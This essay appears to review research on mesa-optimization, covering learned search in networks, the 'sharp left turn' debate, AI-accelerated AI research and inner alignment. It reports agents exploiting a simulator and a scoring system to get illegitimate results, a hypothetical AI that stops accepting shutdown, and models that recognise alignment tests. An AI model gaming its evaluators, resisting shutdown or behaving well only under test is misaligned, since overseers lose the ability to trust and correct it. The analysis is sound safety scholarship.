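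Every method in both experiments used a capable language model to propose changes, so none resembles natural selection with its random mutations. The experiments compare different ways to divide the work between an agent and a selection rule, and they hold only some resources equal. Borthwick and colleagues limited the number of evaluations but not the amount of thinking per candidate. Zhang and colleagues limited the number of rounds, but the cost per round varied widely. On two further benchmarks, AEvo beat the fixed procedures but cost about three times as much per round.

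An agent's freedom to choose its own methods also lets it find shortcuts. While developing the cloud scheduling task, Borthwick and colleagues found that Autoresearch had read the future availability of cheap computers from the simulator, which brought its cost down to 85.4, lower than any legitimate program achieved. The other two methods never did this in more than 20 preliminary runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two of three runs exploited the scoring system once the protective outer structure was gone, while the third reached 1,167 cycles legitimately. Lo and Zhao's model of directed search does not include this kind of interference with the evaluator.

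## How optimization is divided between training and the trained agent

A chess program finds good moves partly because training shaped how it rates positions, and partly because it calculates lines during the game. Hubinger and colleagues built a simple model, which measures optimization power in bits, to predict how this work will be divided between training and the trained agent on a given task. They also use the model to make an argument about when training will produce a mesa-optimizer.

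### A budget of bits

Suppose an environment has *N* different instances, and success in each requires a completely different policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It can spend them on tuning the agent for particular instances, or on building an agent that does *x* bits of optimization of its own in every instance it meets. Building such an agent costs *f*(*x*) bits, and tuning shares out the rest evenly among the instances:

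bits per instance = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

The agent can direct its whole search at the instance it faces, so the formula doesn't divide *x* by *N*. The model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that gives the largest total, subject to *f*(*x*) ≤ *P*.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*. If *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000, the best *x* is *N*/2, up to a limit of 100, where building the agent uses the whole budget.

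| Instances | Best *x* | Cost of building the agent | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 75 | 5,625 | 29.2 | 104.2 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, training can tune the agent thoroughly for each one, and search adds almost nothing. With 1,000 instances, training can do so little tuning for each one that it is best to do none and use all the available optimization to build the strongest possible searcher. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants, which natural selection has to tune directly, have simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can have much more complex ones.

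The amounts of search depend on the assumption of a squared cost, but the direction of the result doesn't. If each extra bit of search doubled the cost of building the agent, so that *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ, the best agent for 1,000 instances would do only 10.5 bits of search, and the total would be 19 bits instead of 100.

### Whether the bits add up

The model's weakest step is adding the bits used to choose a policy to the bits used to choose an action, which works only if the two efforts don't overlap. Suppose training sets ten of a lock's twenty switches correctly, and the agent then works out the other ten. Each contributes 10 bits, and the lock opens. If the agent instead works out the same ten switches that training had already set, the formula still gives 20 bits, but the lock stays shut.

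The model also exaggerates how much training's contribution is divided among instances, because few tasks require a completely different policy for each one. In chess, a habit of not leaving the queen undefended helps in nearly every position, so dividing training's contribution by the number of positions greatly understates it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that *N* is vague, since an environment can keep the same broad features while its details vary at random.

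Another assumption is that the amount of optimization needed to build a searcher doesn't depend on *N*, because a search algorithm is much the same in every instance. This is plausible for chess, where the same rules let a program predict the result of any move from any position. But an agent can't search usefully in a new instance unless it can predict what its actions will do there. If each bit of search also required one bit of built-in knowledge about each instance, building the searcher would take *x*² + *Nx* bits of optimization. The total would simplify to (*P* − *x*²)/*N*, and the best amount of search would always be zero.

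If we measure performance instead of bits, variety still favours search, but only once training can no longer cover every instance well enough. Suppose each instance takes 20 bits to solve and further bits are useless. The budget of 10,000 bits then covers up to 500 instances by tuning alone, so the agent doesn't need to search. At 1,000 instances, tuning supplies only 10 bits each. An agent that does about 10 bits of search can make up the difference, which uses about 100 bits of the budget.

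Computation changes the argument more. An agent that guesses blindly needs about 2ˣ attempts to do *x* bits of search, so the 75 bits in the table would take about 4 × 10²² attempts in every instance. An agent that gets a helpful signal after each step, like the lock picker who listens for clicks, might need fewer than a hundred. The paper notes that limited computing power must put some maximum on *x*, but the model otherwise leaves out the computation that the agent's search requires. The agent has to search again every time the system runs, whereas training happens once. An instance that comes up a million times is therefore a good candidate for training, even in a highly varied environment.

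### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues give a second reason to expect search, which doesn't depend on variety. Base optimizers generally favour simple learned algorithms, and a search procedure can be a compressed version of the policy it produces. Suppose a system must output a path through one long, complicated maze. A general path-finding algorithm has a much shorter description than a list of every turn. A base optimizer with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions may therefore find an algorithm that can solve any maze, even though training contained only one. The toy model predicts almost no search in this case, because *N* is 1.

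Penalties on running time instead favour agents that store ready-made rules of thumb over agents that work out an answer when they need it. The paper speculates that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit able to solve a problem can ever be a mesa-optimizer. Memory weakens the time penalty, because a network that can save intermediate results has longer to finish a calculation. If a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, a time penalty favours one whose objective is quick to compute, and that objective may be a poor substitute for the base objective.

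Gradient descent may also fail to reach an efficient searcher. Suppose that, in the example with 150 instances, search does not work until training has used 2,000 extra bits to build its parts. The finished agent would have a total of 90.8 bits, compared with 66.7 without search, but halfway through building those parts the total would fall to 60. A process that only follows immediate improvements might never finish building the search.

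### Training against search in board games

In an early measurement of how much search can add, DeepMind in 2017 rated its Go program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with tree search and 3,055 with its neural network alone. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of about ten to one. Taken literally, the gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. No training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of Go positions, so if each position counted as a separate instance, tuning would contribute practically nothing under the toy model. Most of what the network had learned must have carried over to positions that never came up in training.

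AlphaGo Zero was not a mesa-optimizer as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines the term, since its programmers wrote the tree search. Training and search were also less separate than the ratings suggest. During training, the network learned to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so the results of search in one round shaped the network used in the next.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computation in training can replace computation during play. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and then varied how many positions they searched per move. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, until it was barely searching.

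The rate compares multiples of compute rather than amounts, so it doesn't show whether training or search uses less. Suppose training uses as much compute as searching for a million moves. Increasing training tenfold then adds nine million moves' worth of compute but reduces the compute for each move by fourteen fifteenths, so it saves compute overall after about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected play to need much less compute than training. He attributes the gap in scale to the fact that a search has to find a good answer for one position, while training has to do so for the whole range of positions. Hubinger and colleagues divide by *N* for the same reason.

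Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of their games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won, which is best-of-*n* sampling. He could not tell whether this match was more than a coincidence.

### Longer reasoning against further training

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer, and reinforcement learning trains them to use it well. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the gains from this training with the gains from longer reasoning, using charts that OpenAI had published for its models o1 and o3. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 100 times more reasoning at run time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning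 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that matching the first gain through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more of it. Ten times more training was therefore equivalent to about three times more reasoning, whereas in Hex it was equivalent to 15 times more search.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes rest on a few points from charts with no numbers on the computation axis and depend heavily on the training algorithm. In a study it cites, one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in computation. Training can also replace some of the computation that models used to do at run time. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark, and by December a newer model needed about 5 million.

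Estimates also disagree on how much run-time computation an increase in pretraining is worth. Ord takes 100 times more training computation to be worth roughly 1,000 times more run-time computation, citing Jones and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. But Jones's rate gives only about 225 times, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes the model in the 2023 study as a one-for-one trade, in which doubling either kind of computation and halving the other leaves performance unchanged.

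How much of a model's ability comes from pretraining at all became a live dispute in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures:

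| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are nearly equal in pretraining but 22 points apart in capability, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest score. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found a similar pattern in 19 openly available reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. Pretraining still matters, however. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years, although Ord wrote in 2025 that progress in pretraining had stalled.

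These comparisons don't separate reinforcement learning from reasoning at run time, and fully separating them may be impossible. When Ord compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the reasoning version was only slightly better than its predecessor at the same length of answer. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times more reasoning. Training had raised the value of the agent's own work, and a sum of two independent terms can't represent that interaction. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds the same effect in a mathematical model that splits one budget between training and repeated attempts. As long as training keeps making each further attempt more useful, the best split gives more to training than a calculation that ignores this effect would suggest.

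Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered the toy model's question in terms of computation. A small model takes less computation to run, so it can make more attempts with the same amount. A model with 700 million parameters can make 100 attempts with the computation that a model with 70 billion uses for one. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 is right. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that anyone who plans to sample repeatedly should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual rule recommends. They confirmed this by training such models, although all had fewer than a billion parameters.

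Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so in practice something still has to pick out the right attempt. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simple model in which a scoring program does this. In this model, extra attempts beat extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Longer reasoning is not always the best use of a budget. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to imitate written reasoning with models trained to answer directly. For a given training budget, a larger model that answered directly was at least as accurate at every size tested. The reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long, and became competitive on running cost mainly on open-ended questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems direct machine-learning experiments, extra reasoning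 made Claude Opus 5.0's use of experimental computation 1.38 times as efficient but raised total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect on efficiency.

### Search inside trained networks

None of these measurements can show whether a network has learned to search internally, as the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations. The most detailed results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

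In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner. They could predict its moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity. It sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and they showed that training rewarded this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the method. The network contains grids of numbers that match the board, with separate grids for each direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. Planning proceeds in stages:

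- The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
- Its weights extend these marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
- If two paths for the same box remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other grids cut it by 10.5%. Understanding how the network worked also made it possible to extend its abilities. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but strengthening its path-extending weights by 40% enabled it to solve a 40×40 level.

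Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Their network is the best case so far, but whether it qualifies depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The network uses the same numbers as both the plan and the estimate of its value, and it never lists complete plans and scores them. Its training reward included a small penalty for every step, but the numbers don't record a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that one connects first, and the team was able to exploit this to make it take the longer one. The preference for short paths therefore comes from how the search runs and isn't represented in anything the search evaluates.

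Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, but in 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that the network also looks ahead by itself. They altered its internal activity on individual squares and found that the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the next move. This is a reason to doubt Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that built-in search would reduce the pressure to learn it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found look-ahead of up to seven moves and evidence that the network considers several lines. The network probably learned to look ahead because it is trained to predict the tree search's choices, and looking ahead helps it do that.

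In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but ended up with a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these cases, but the last layers replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers weakened this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

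If these positions had come up in training, the tree search would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the failure. The preference for safe play probably came from ordinary games, where it is usually right, and the layers that impose it also make the network a much stronger player. In the toy model's terms, tuning worked against search in these positions, so the bits of one should be subtracted from the bits of the other. The finding also weakens the inference that a network containing a search will act on the search's result.

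Language models provide a third line of evidence, because they can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained on simple line-fitting problems. Their predictions were close to those that gradient descent would reach from the examples in the prompt. In some constructions, each layer of the transformer performs one step of gradient descent. If the trained transformers work this way, training by gradient descent has produced a network that itself runs gradient descent.

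However, *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that most of the related proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Fitting a line also involves no choice of actions, so Taufeeque and colleagues don't count it as agentic.

Reasoning models may search by writing down possible solutions and rejecting some of them. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a search through chains of reasoning, after which reinforcement learning trains the model to produce the successful ones. AlphaGo Zero uses the same cycle with moves instead of text. But a model could write such text because training rewarded similar text, without comparing the candidates against any goal that it represents. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether today's AI agents optimize a goal internally.

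## Whether a faster agent escapes the process that built it

Some researchers expect training to produce agents that then gain abilities much faster than training could provide. Their main precedent is human history, because people's abilities have grown far faster than natural selection can improve a species. They worry that an AI that did the same would outgrow any good behaviour it had learned in training.

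### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted a "sharp left turn", at which an AI's abilities start to carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and its alignment does not. Steven Byrnes's review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, notes that Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* had made a similar point. The argument has four steps:

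1. Natural selection built a learner, the human brain, that gains abilities far faster than natural selection does.
2. Natural selection could not correct people's aims in the time it took them to gain those abilities.
3. Training stands to an AI as natural selection stood to humans.
4. An AI's abilities may therefore outrun the training that shaped its aims.

In support of the first step, Soares points out that humans landed on the Moon without natural selection weeding out the worst rocket engineers over many generations. With machines, people fly much faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more cargo. They have also invented condoms, which prevent conception.

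Soares argues that an AI's abilities would spread further than its aims. Accurate reasoning helps with almost any task, so many kinds of training push an AI towards it, just as people who count apples and people who count coins learn the same arithmetic. No similar force pushes the AI's aims towards those its developers intended, since good reasoning can serve almost any aim.

In one of Soares's examples, a fictional company called OpenMind trains an AI to let its operators remove it from video games, and concludes that alignment is easy. Later the AI becomes able to reason well about the wider world, where it can achieve very little if people shut it down. Accepting shutdown now conflicts with the AI's other aims, and Soares expects the AI to stop accepting it.

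None of this requires an AI to rewrite itself. People far outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares also expects tests of earlier models to look reassuring until the turn, and admits that this is an inconvenient feature of the prediction. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could AI systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but Soares can't specify those thresholds in advance.

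### Pope's count of brain updates

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities took off suddenly, but attributes this to a peculiarity of natural selection. Animals pass on only their genes, so what they learn during their lives is lost when they die. Humans got around this by passing on some of their knowledge through culture.

Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as natural selection. On this account, brains had always learned quickly, and progress sped up because culture began to preserve more of what they learned.

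Training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced, and companies spend most of their computation on one large model instead of training millions of small ones and erasing them after a single outer step. Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but this wastes little computation because each model uses much more than the last. If every model used ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 11% as much as the newest.

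Pope argues that to repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal ignores human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, even to maximize capabilities. In one earlier method with an inner and an outer loop, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

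Pope's count treats each brain update as worth at least one generation of natural selection. Pope supports this only by remarking that the brain is probably the stronger optimizer, but that is part of what a comparison of the two should establish. The result also depends heavily on how much culture preserves. If culture preserved only one part in a billion, it would add roughly one update per generation and no longer outpace natural selection.

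Counting bits gives a rough check on whether culture is faster than natural selection. Under Worden's limit, natural selection gains at most about 1 bit per generation when each pair has four offspring. Culture would then be faster if each of Pope's roughly 120,000 surviving updates were worth more than about 0.000008 bits. Hledík and colleagues' limit allows up to 2,000 bits per generation for a sexual population of 1,000, which would raise the threshold to about 0.017 bits per update.

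Culture probably passes both tests easily, since 2,000 bits is only 250 bytes, or about two sentences of text. But the bits in a library and the bits in a genome are about different things, and most of what people write down has little effect on survival. Pope is very likely right that culture is faster, but the figure of 100,000 doesn't measure how much faster.

### Replies to Pope

Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities took off, and the cause is absent from AI development, evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars sometimes explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from those explosions except not to use landmines.

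Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this "quite a leap". Mowshowitz argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent, since it excludes any case with a known cause that didn't directly apply to AI. Mowshowitz also thinks other carmakers should take an interest if the company with the landmines dominated the market and built the best cars. Pope replied that the example was meant to show two situations that look alike but have completely different causes.

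Pope's principle seems reasonable if the explanation is complete, but the explanation leaves out the abilities that human culture depends on. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching older ones, and humpback whales learn songs from each other, so what animals learn does not always die with them. Human culture must also have needed brains, and probably language, that could copy knowledge accurately enough for it to accumulate. If a modest change in brains was enough to turn occasional copying into steady accumulation, a modest change in AI systems might have a similar effect, and Pope's arithmetic doesn't rule this out.

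Pope also allows two exceptions. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out their own training data, such as by running biology experiments to become better at bioengineering. Pope accepts that both are somewhat like culture, because the output of one generation helps train the next. But neither would suddenly produce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it, and developers could study both in existing systems first.

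Pope argues that alignment would survive AI-driven research. Pope pairs eight alignment techniques with eleven recent technical advances and expects none of the 88 combinations to go badly wrong. For example, training on human feedback should still work after developers change the balance between model size and data. The main exception is research on a network's internal structure, which may have to start again when the design changes. Pope considers it riskier to let models choose their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data, and repeated rounds of selection could gradually shift those values.

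Developers can test these combinations, which is an advantage over arguing from prehistory. But the tests would not settle the question for Soares, because they would all use models from before the turn.

### Training since 2023

Reinforcement learning over long reasoning has made AI training look somewhat more like Pope's account of evolution. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from reasoning and from training after pretraining.

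If we count each token that a reasoning model writes as an inner step, as Pope counts brain updates, the longest tasks involve about a million inner steps for each reward. This is about 1,200 times fewer than Pope counts for a human generation. When an attempt ends, whatever the model worked out is lost unless training changes the weights, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it.

Memory across sessions removes some of this loss. Many AI agents can now save notes and programs, so they can build on earlier work without changing their weights. Suppose a company releases a new version every three months, and 1,000 copies of an agent each take one step per second and share their notes. They would take 7.8 billion steps between versions, about six times as many as the brain in Pope's comparison takes in a generation.

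This figure has the same weakness as Pope's, because most steps teach the agents nothing they will use again. It does show that the number of inner steps no longer separates AI from the human case as clearly as it did in 2023. The two cases still differ in that people can read the notes, delete them or shut down the copies, while natural selection had no equivalent controls.

Researchers have also used training to discover better ways to learn. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh and colleagues had a population of agents play Atari games while a separate network supplied their learning rule. The method estimated which small changes to the rule would improve the agents' learning and adjusted the network accordingly. The resulting rule outperformed several human-designed rules, including on some unfamiliar tasks.

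An outer process therefore built a better learning rule than experts had. But the researchers had defined the range of rules it could find, and it kept correcting the rule as the agents learned, which a process that acts only once per generation cannot do.

### AI's share of AI research

The first of Pope's exceptions is now under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied it using Anthropic's internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

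METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress in publicly available models can also fit a single jump followed by the old rate. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

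Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the rate of progress doubled, research labour must have grown by much more. Capabilities depend on both computation and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods require both research labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour.

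Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the improvement in methods, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour, then raises this to about 10 because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa had earlier estimated only that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, based on an eightfold increase in the code they merged per day. These figures are much less certain than the doubling, because they depend on a simple economic model or on people's impressions of their own speed.

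The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, is weak evidence that AI is building better AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and used computing power it already had. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

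Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 8% and then 6.4%, the effect gradually fades, but if it leads to 12% and then 14.4%, progress keeps accelerating even without more computation.

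Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than expected. The rate of progress doubled without running short of computation, which also rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. Computation could still limit progress later, and some methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

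A doubling is far smaller than a 100,000-fold increase, so the evidence so far fits Pope's expectation of a less abrupt change. It also differs from Soares's picture, because each new model still goes through training. AI is speeding up the outer process instead of escaping it, and the people who check the results are increasingly the slowest participants.

### Slow processes as a backstop

A slow outer process can still correct a faster inner one. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen gives the example of a DeepMind program for a capture-the-flag video game. Each of 30 agents learned quickly from the points it earned during play, but an agent could collect many points while its team lost. A slower process therefore compared the agents by match results. It replaced the worst ones with altered copies of better ones, and also adjusted how much reward they received for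 different kinds of points.

Bankruptcy plays a similar role in markets. A company can plan with any methods and internal targets it likes, but it eventually has to make money. Sears, once a dominant American retailer, took decades to decline. Business shifted to its competitors without anyone having to identify which of its decisions were wrong.

Natural selection still acts on people. Suppose 1% of people carry genes that lead them to raise three children while others raise two, and their children always inherit those genes. The ratio of carriers to everyone else grows by half in each generation, so carriers become the majority after 12 generations, or 240 years at Pope's 20 years per generation. If carriers have only 5% more children than others, it takes 95 generations, or 1,900 years. The second step of Soares's argument is therefore about timing, since natural selection can still change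 what people want, but people invent new technologies much faster.

A backstop works only if other candidates remain after one fails. This is true of retailers but might not be true of a single AI system that runs much of the economy. The outer test also has to measure the right thing. Bankruptcy removes firms that lose money, so it may put no pressure on a profitable company whose AI harms other people. Even a good test fails if the inner agent can interfere with it. Branwen notes that large companies sometimes survive through monopoly or influence over regulators, and a capable AI could have more ways to protect itself.

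### What the argument needs to measure

Most of the argument doesn't require a common scale of optimization power.

| Claim | What would test it | Common scale needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans gain abilities faster than natural selection supplies them | Progress on shared tasks, such as carrying cargo | No |
| Culture is 100,000 times as fast as natural selection | The information gained by each, in the same units | Yes |
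| Natural selection could not correct human aims in time | Time needed for correction, compared with time taken to gain abilities | No |
| AI training resembles natural selection | Whether learning persists, and how often the outer process can intervene | No |
| An inner learner needs billions of times as much optimization power | The power of both processes, in the same units | Yes |
| AI abilities will spread further than AI aims | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations | No |

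Both claims that need a common scale come from Pope's objection. Soares compares humans with other animals on particular tasks, and Pope could also make his main point without a common scale. Human capabilities grew rapidly once people began to keep much more of what they learned, and gradient descent already keeps what it learns at every step. Counting updates or measuring optimization power adds little to this argument except numbers that nobody knows how to check.

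A speed advantage helps an agent escape only if the agent can also interfere with the people or process controlling it. A chess program can examine millions of positions while its operator reaches for the off switch, but it can't stop the operator from turning it off. Pope adds that gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so it gives developers better control than natural selection could have, even if they don't understand the network.

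This control covers only problems that the loss or the developers detect. In a review that ends up mostly pessimistic, Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement about sharp left turns to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI. People who regularly check an AI's work have far more chances to correct its aims than people who let it learn on its own for months.

When research gets faster, supervision takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a new model used to take ten months to develop and one month to test. Skipping the tests would have saved 9% of the total time. If AI cuts development to one month and testing still takes a month, skipping the tests would save half. Kaplan argues that, given the uncertainty about alignment, AI companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and that this oversight will reduce their speed by a growing proportion.

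The tests may also become less informative. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment with 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that a situation looked fake. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, developers may not see its bad behavior, no matter how quickly they could correct it.

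## What human goals show about inner alignment

Natural selection favoured genes only according to how well they spread, yet it produced people who enjoy music and use contraception. Strong optimization for a target therefore does not always produce an agent that pursues it. Developers who train an AI towards a goal could likewise produce an AI that does not pursue that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument. They treat inclusive fitness as roughly the base objective of natural selection. Humans search for ways to reach their own goals, so they do entirely new things, such as building computers. But they rarely care how common their genes are, and their goals can reduce their fitness, for instance when they decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". A single case proves that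 a mismatch can occur but doesn't show how often it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) depends on a stronger conclusion. As Robin Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), we can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing how selection or training shaped it. They note that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. By analogy, they argue, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.

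Soares separated two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The weaker claim is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be very good.

Soares supports the modest claim by imagining that someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. An agent that cared only about fitness would accept at once, while most people would be horrified. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving children who moved to silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. These examples establish the modest claim fairly easily. A commenter added that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists replaced the picture of animals as fitness maximizers with one of separate adaptations that track food, mates, kin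 and other things that usually correlate with fitness.

### Could selection have installed the goal?

Our ancestors could not have pursued inclusive fitness deliberately, because they had no concept of it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky notes that no brain represented natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Inclusive fitness is an even subtler concept, because it depends on shared variation within a breeding population, not on the total share of genes in common. A sister therefore counts as one-half related, while chimpanzees don't count at all, even though they share about 95% of our genes.

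Wanting children is a much simpler goal, and selection could have made it stronger than it is. In a passage from *The Moral Animal* quoted in Econlib (2010), Robert Wright explains that selection instead gave people a love of sex and then a love of the resulting babies. *Perpetually Declining Population?* adds that before cheap, reliable contraception, a specific desire for children probably had little effect on how many a person had.

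Suppose people who wanted children used to have 5.05 on average and everyone else had 5. If children always inherit the desire, the desire takes 462 generations to spread from 1% of people to half. With contraception, the averages might be 3 and 1.5, and the same spread takes seven generations. Selection for the desire for children was therefore very weak as long as the desire for sex led to nearly as many children.

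The genome is also too small to specify each connection in a brain. It has about 3 billion DNA bases, which can hold at most 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing a single bit about each would take about 17,000 times as much space. Genes can specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but they can't adjust the particular connections that will later represent an idea such as "my genes". Gradient descent doesn't have this limit, because it adjusts every weight in a network directly.

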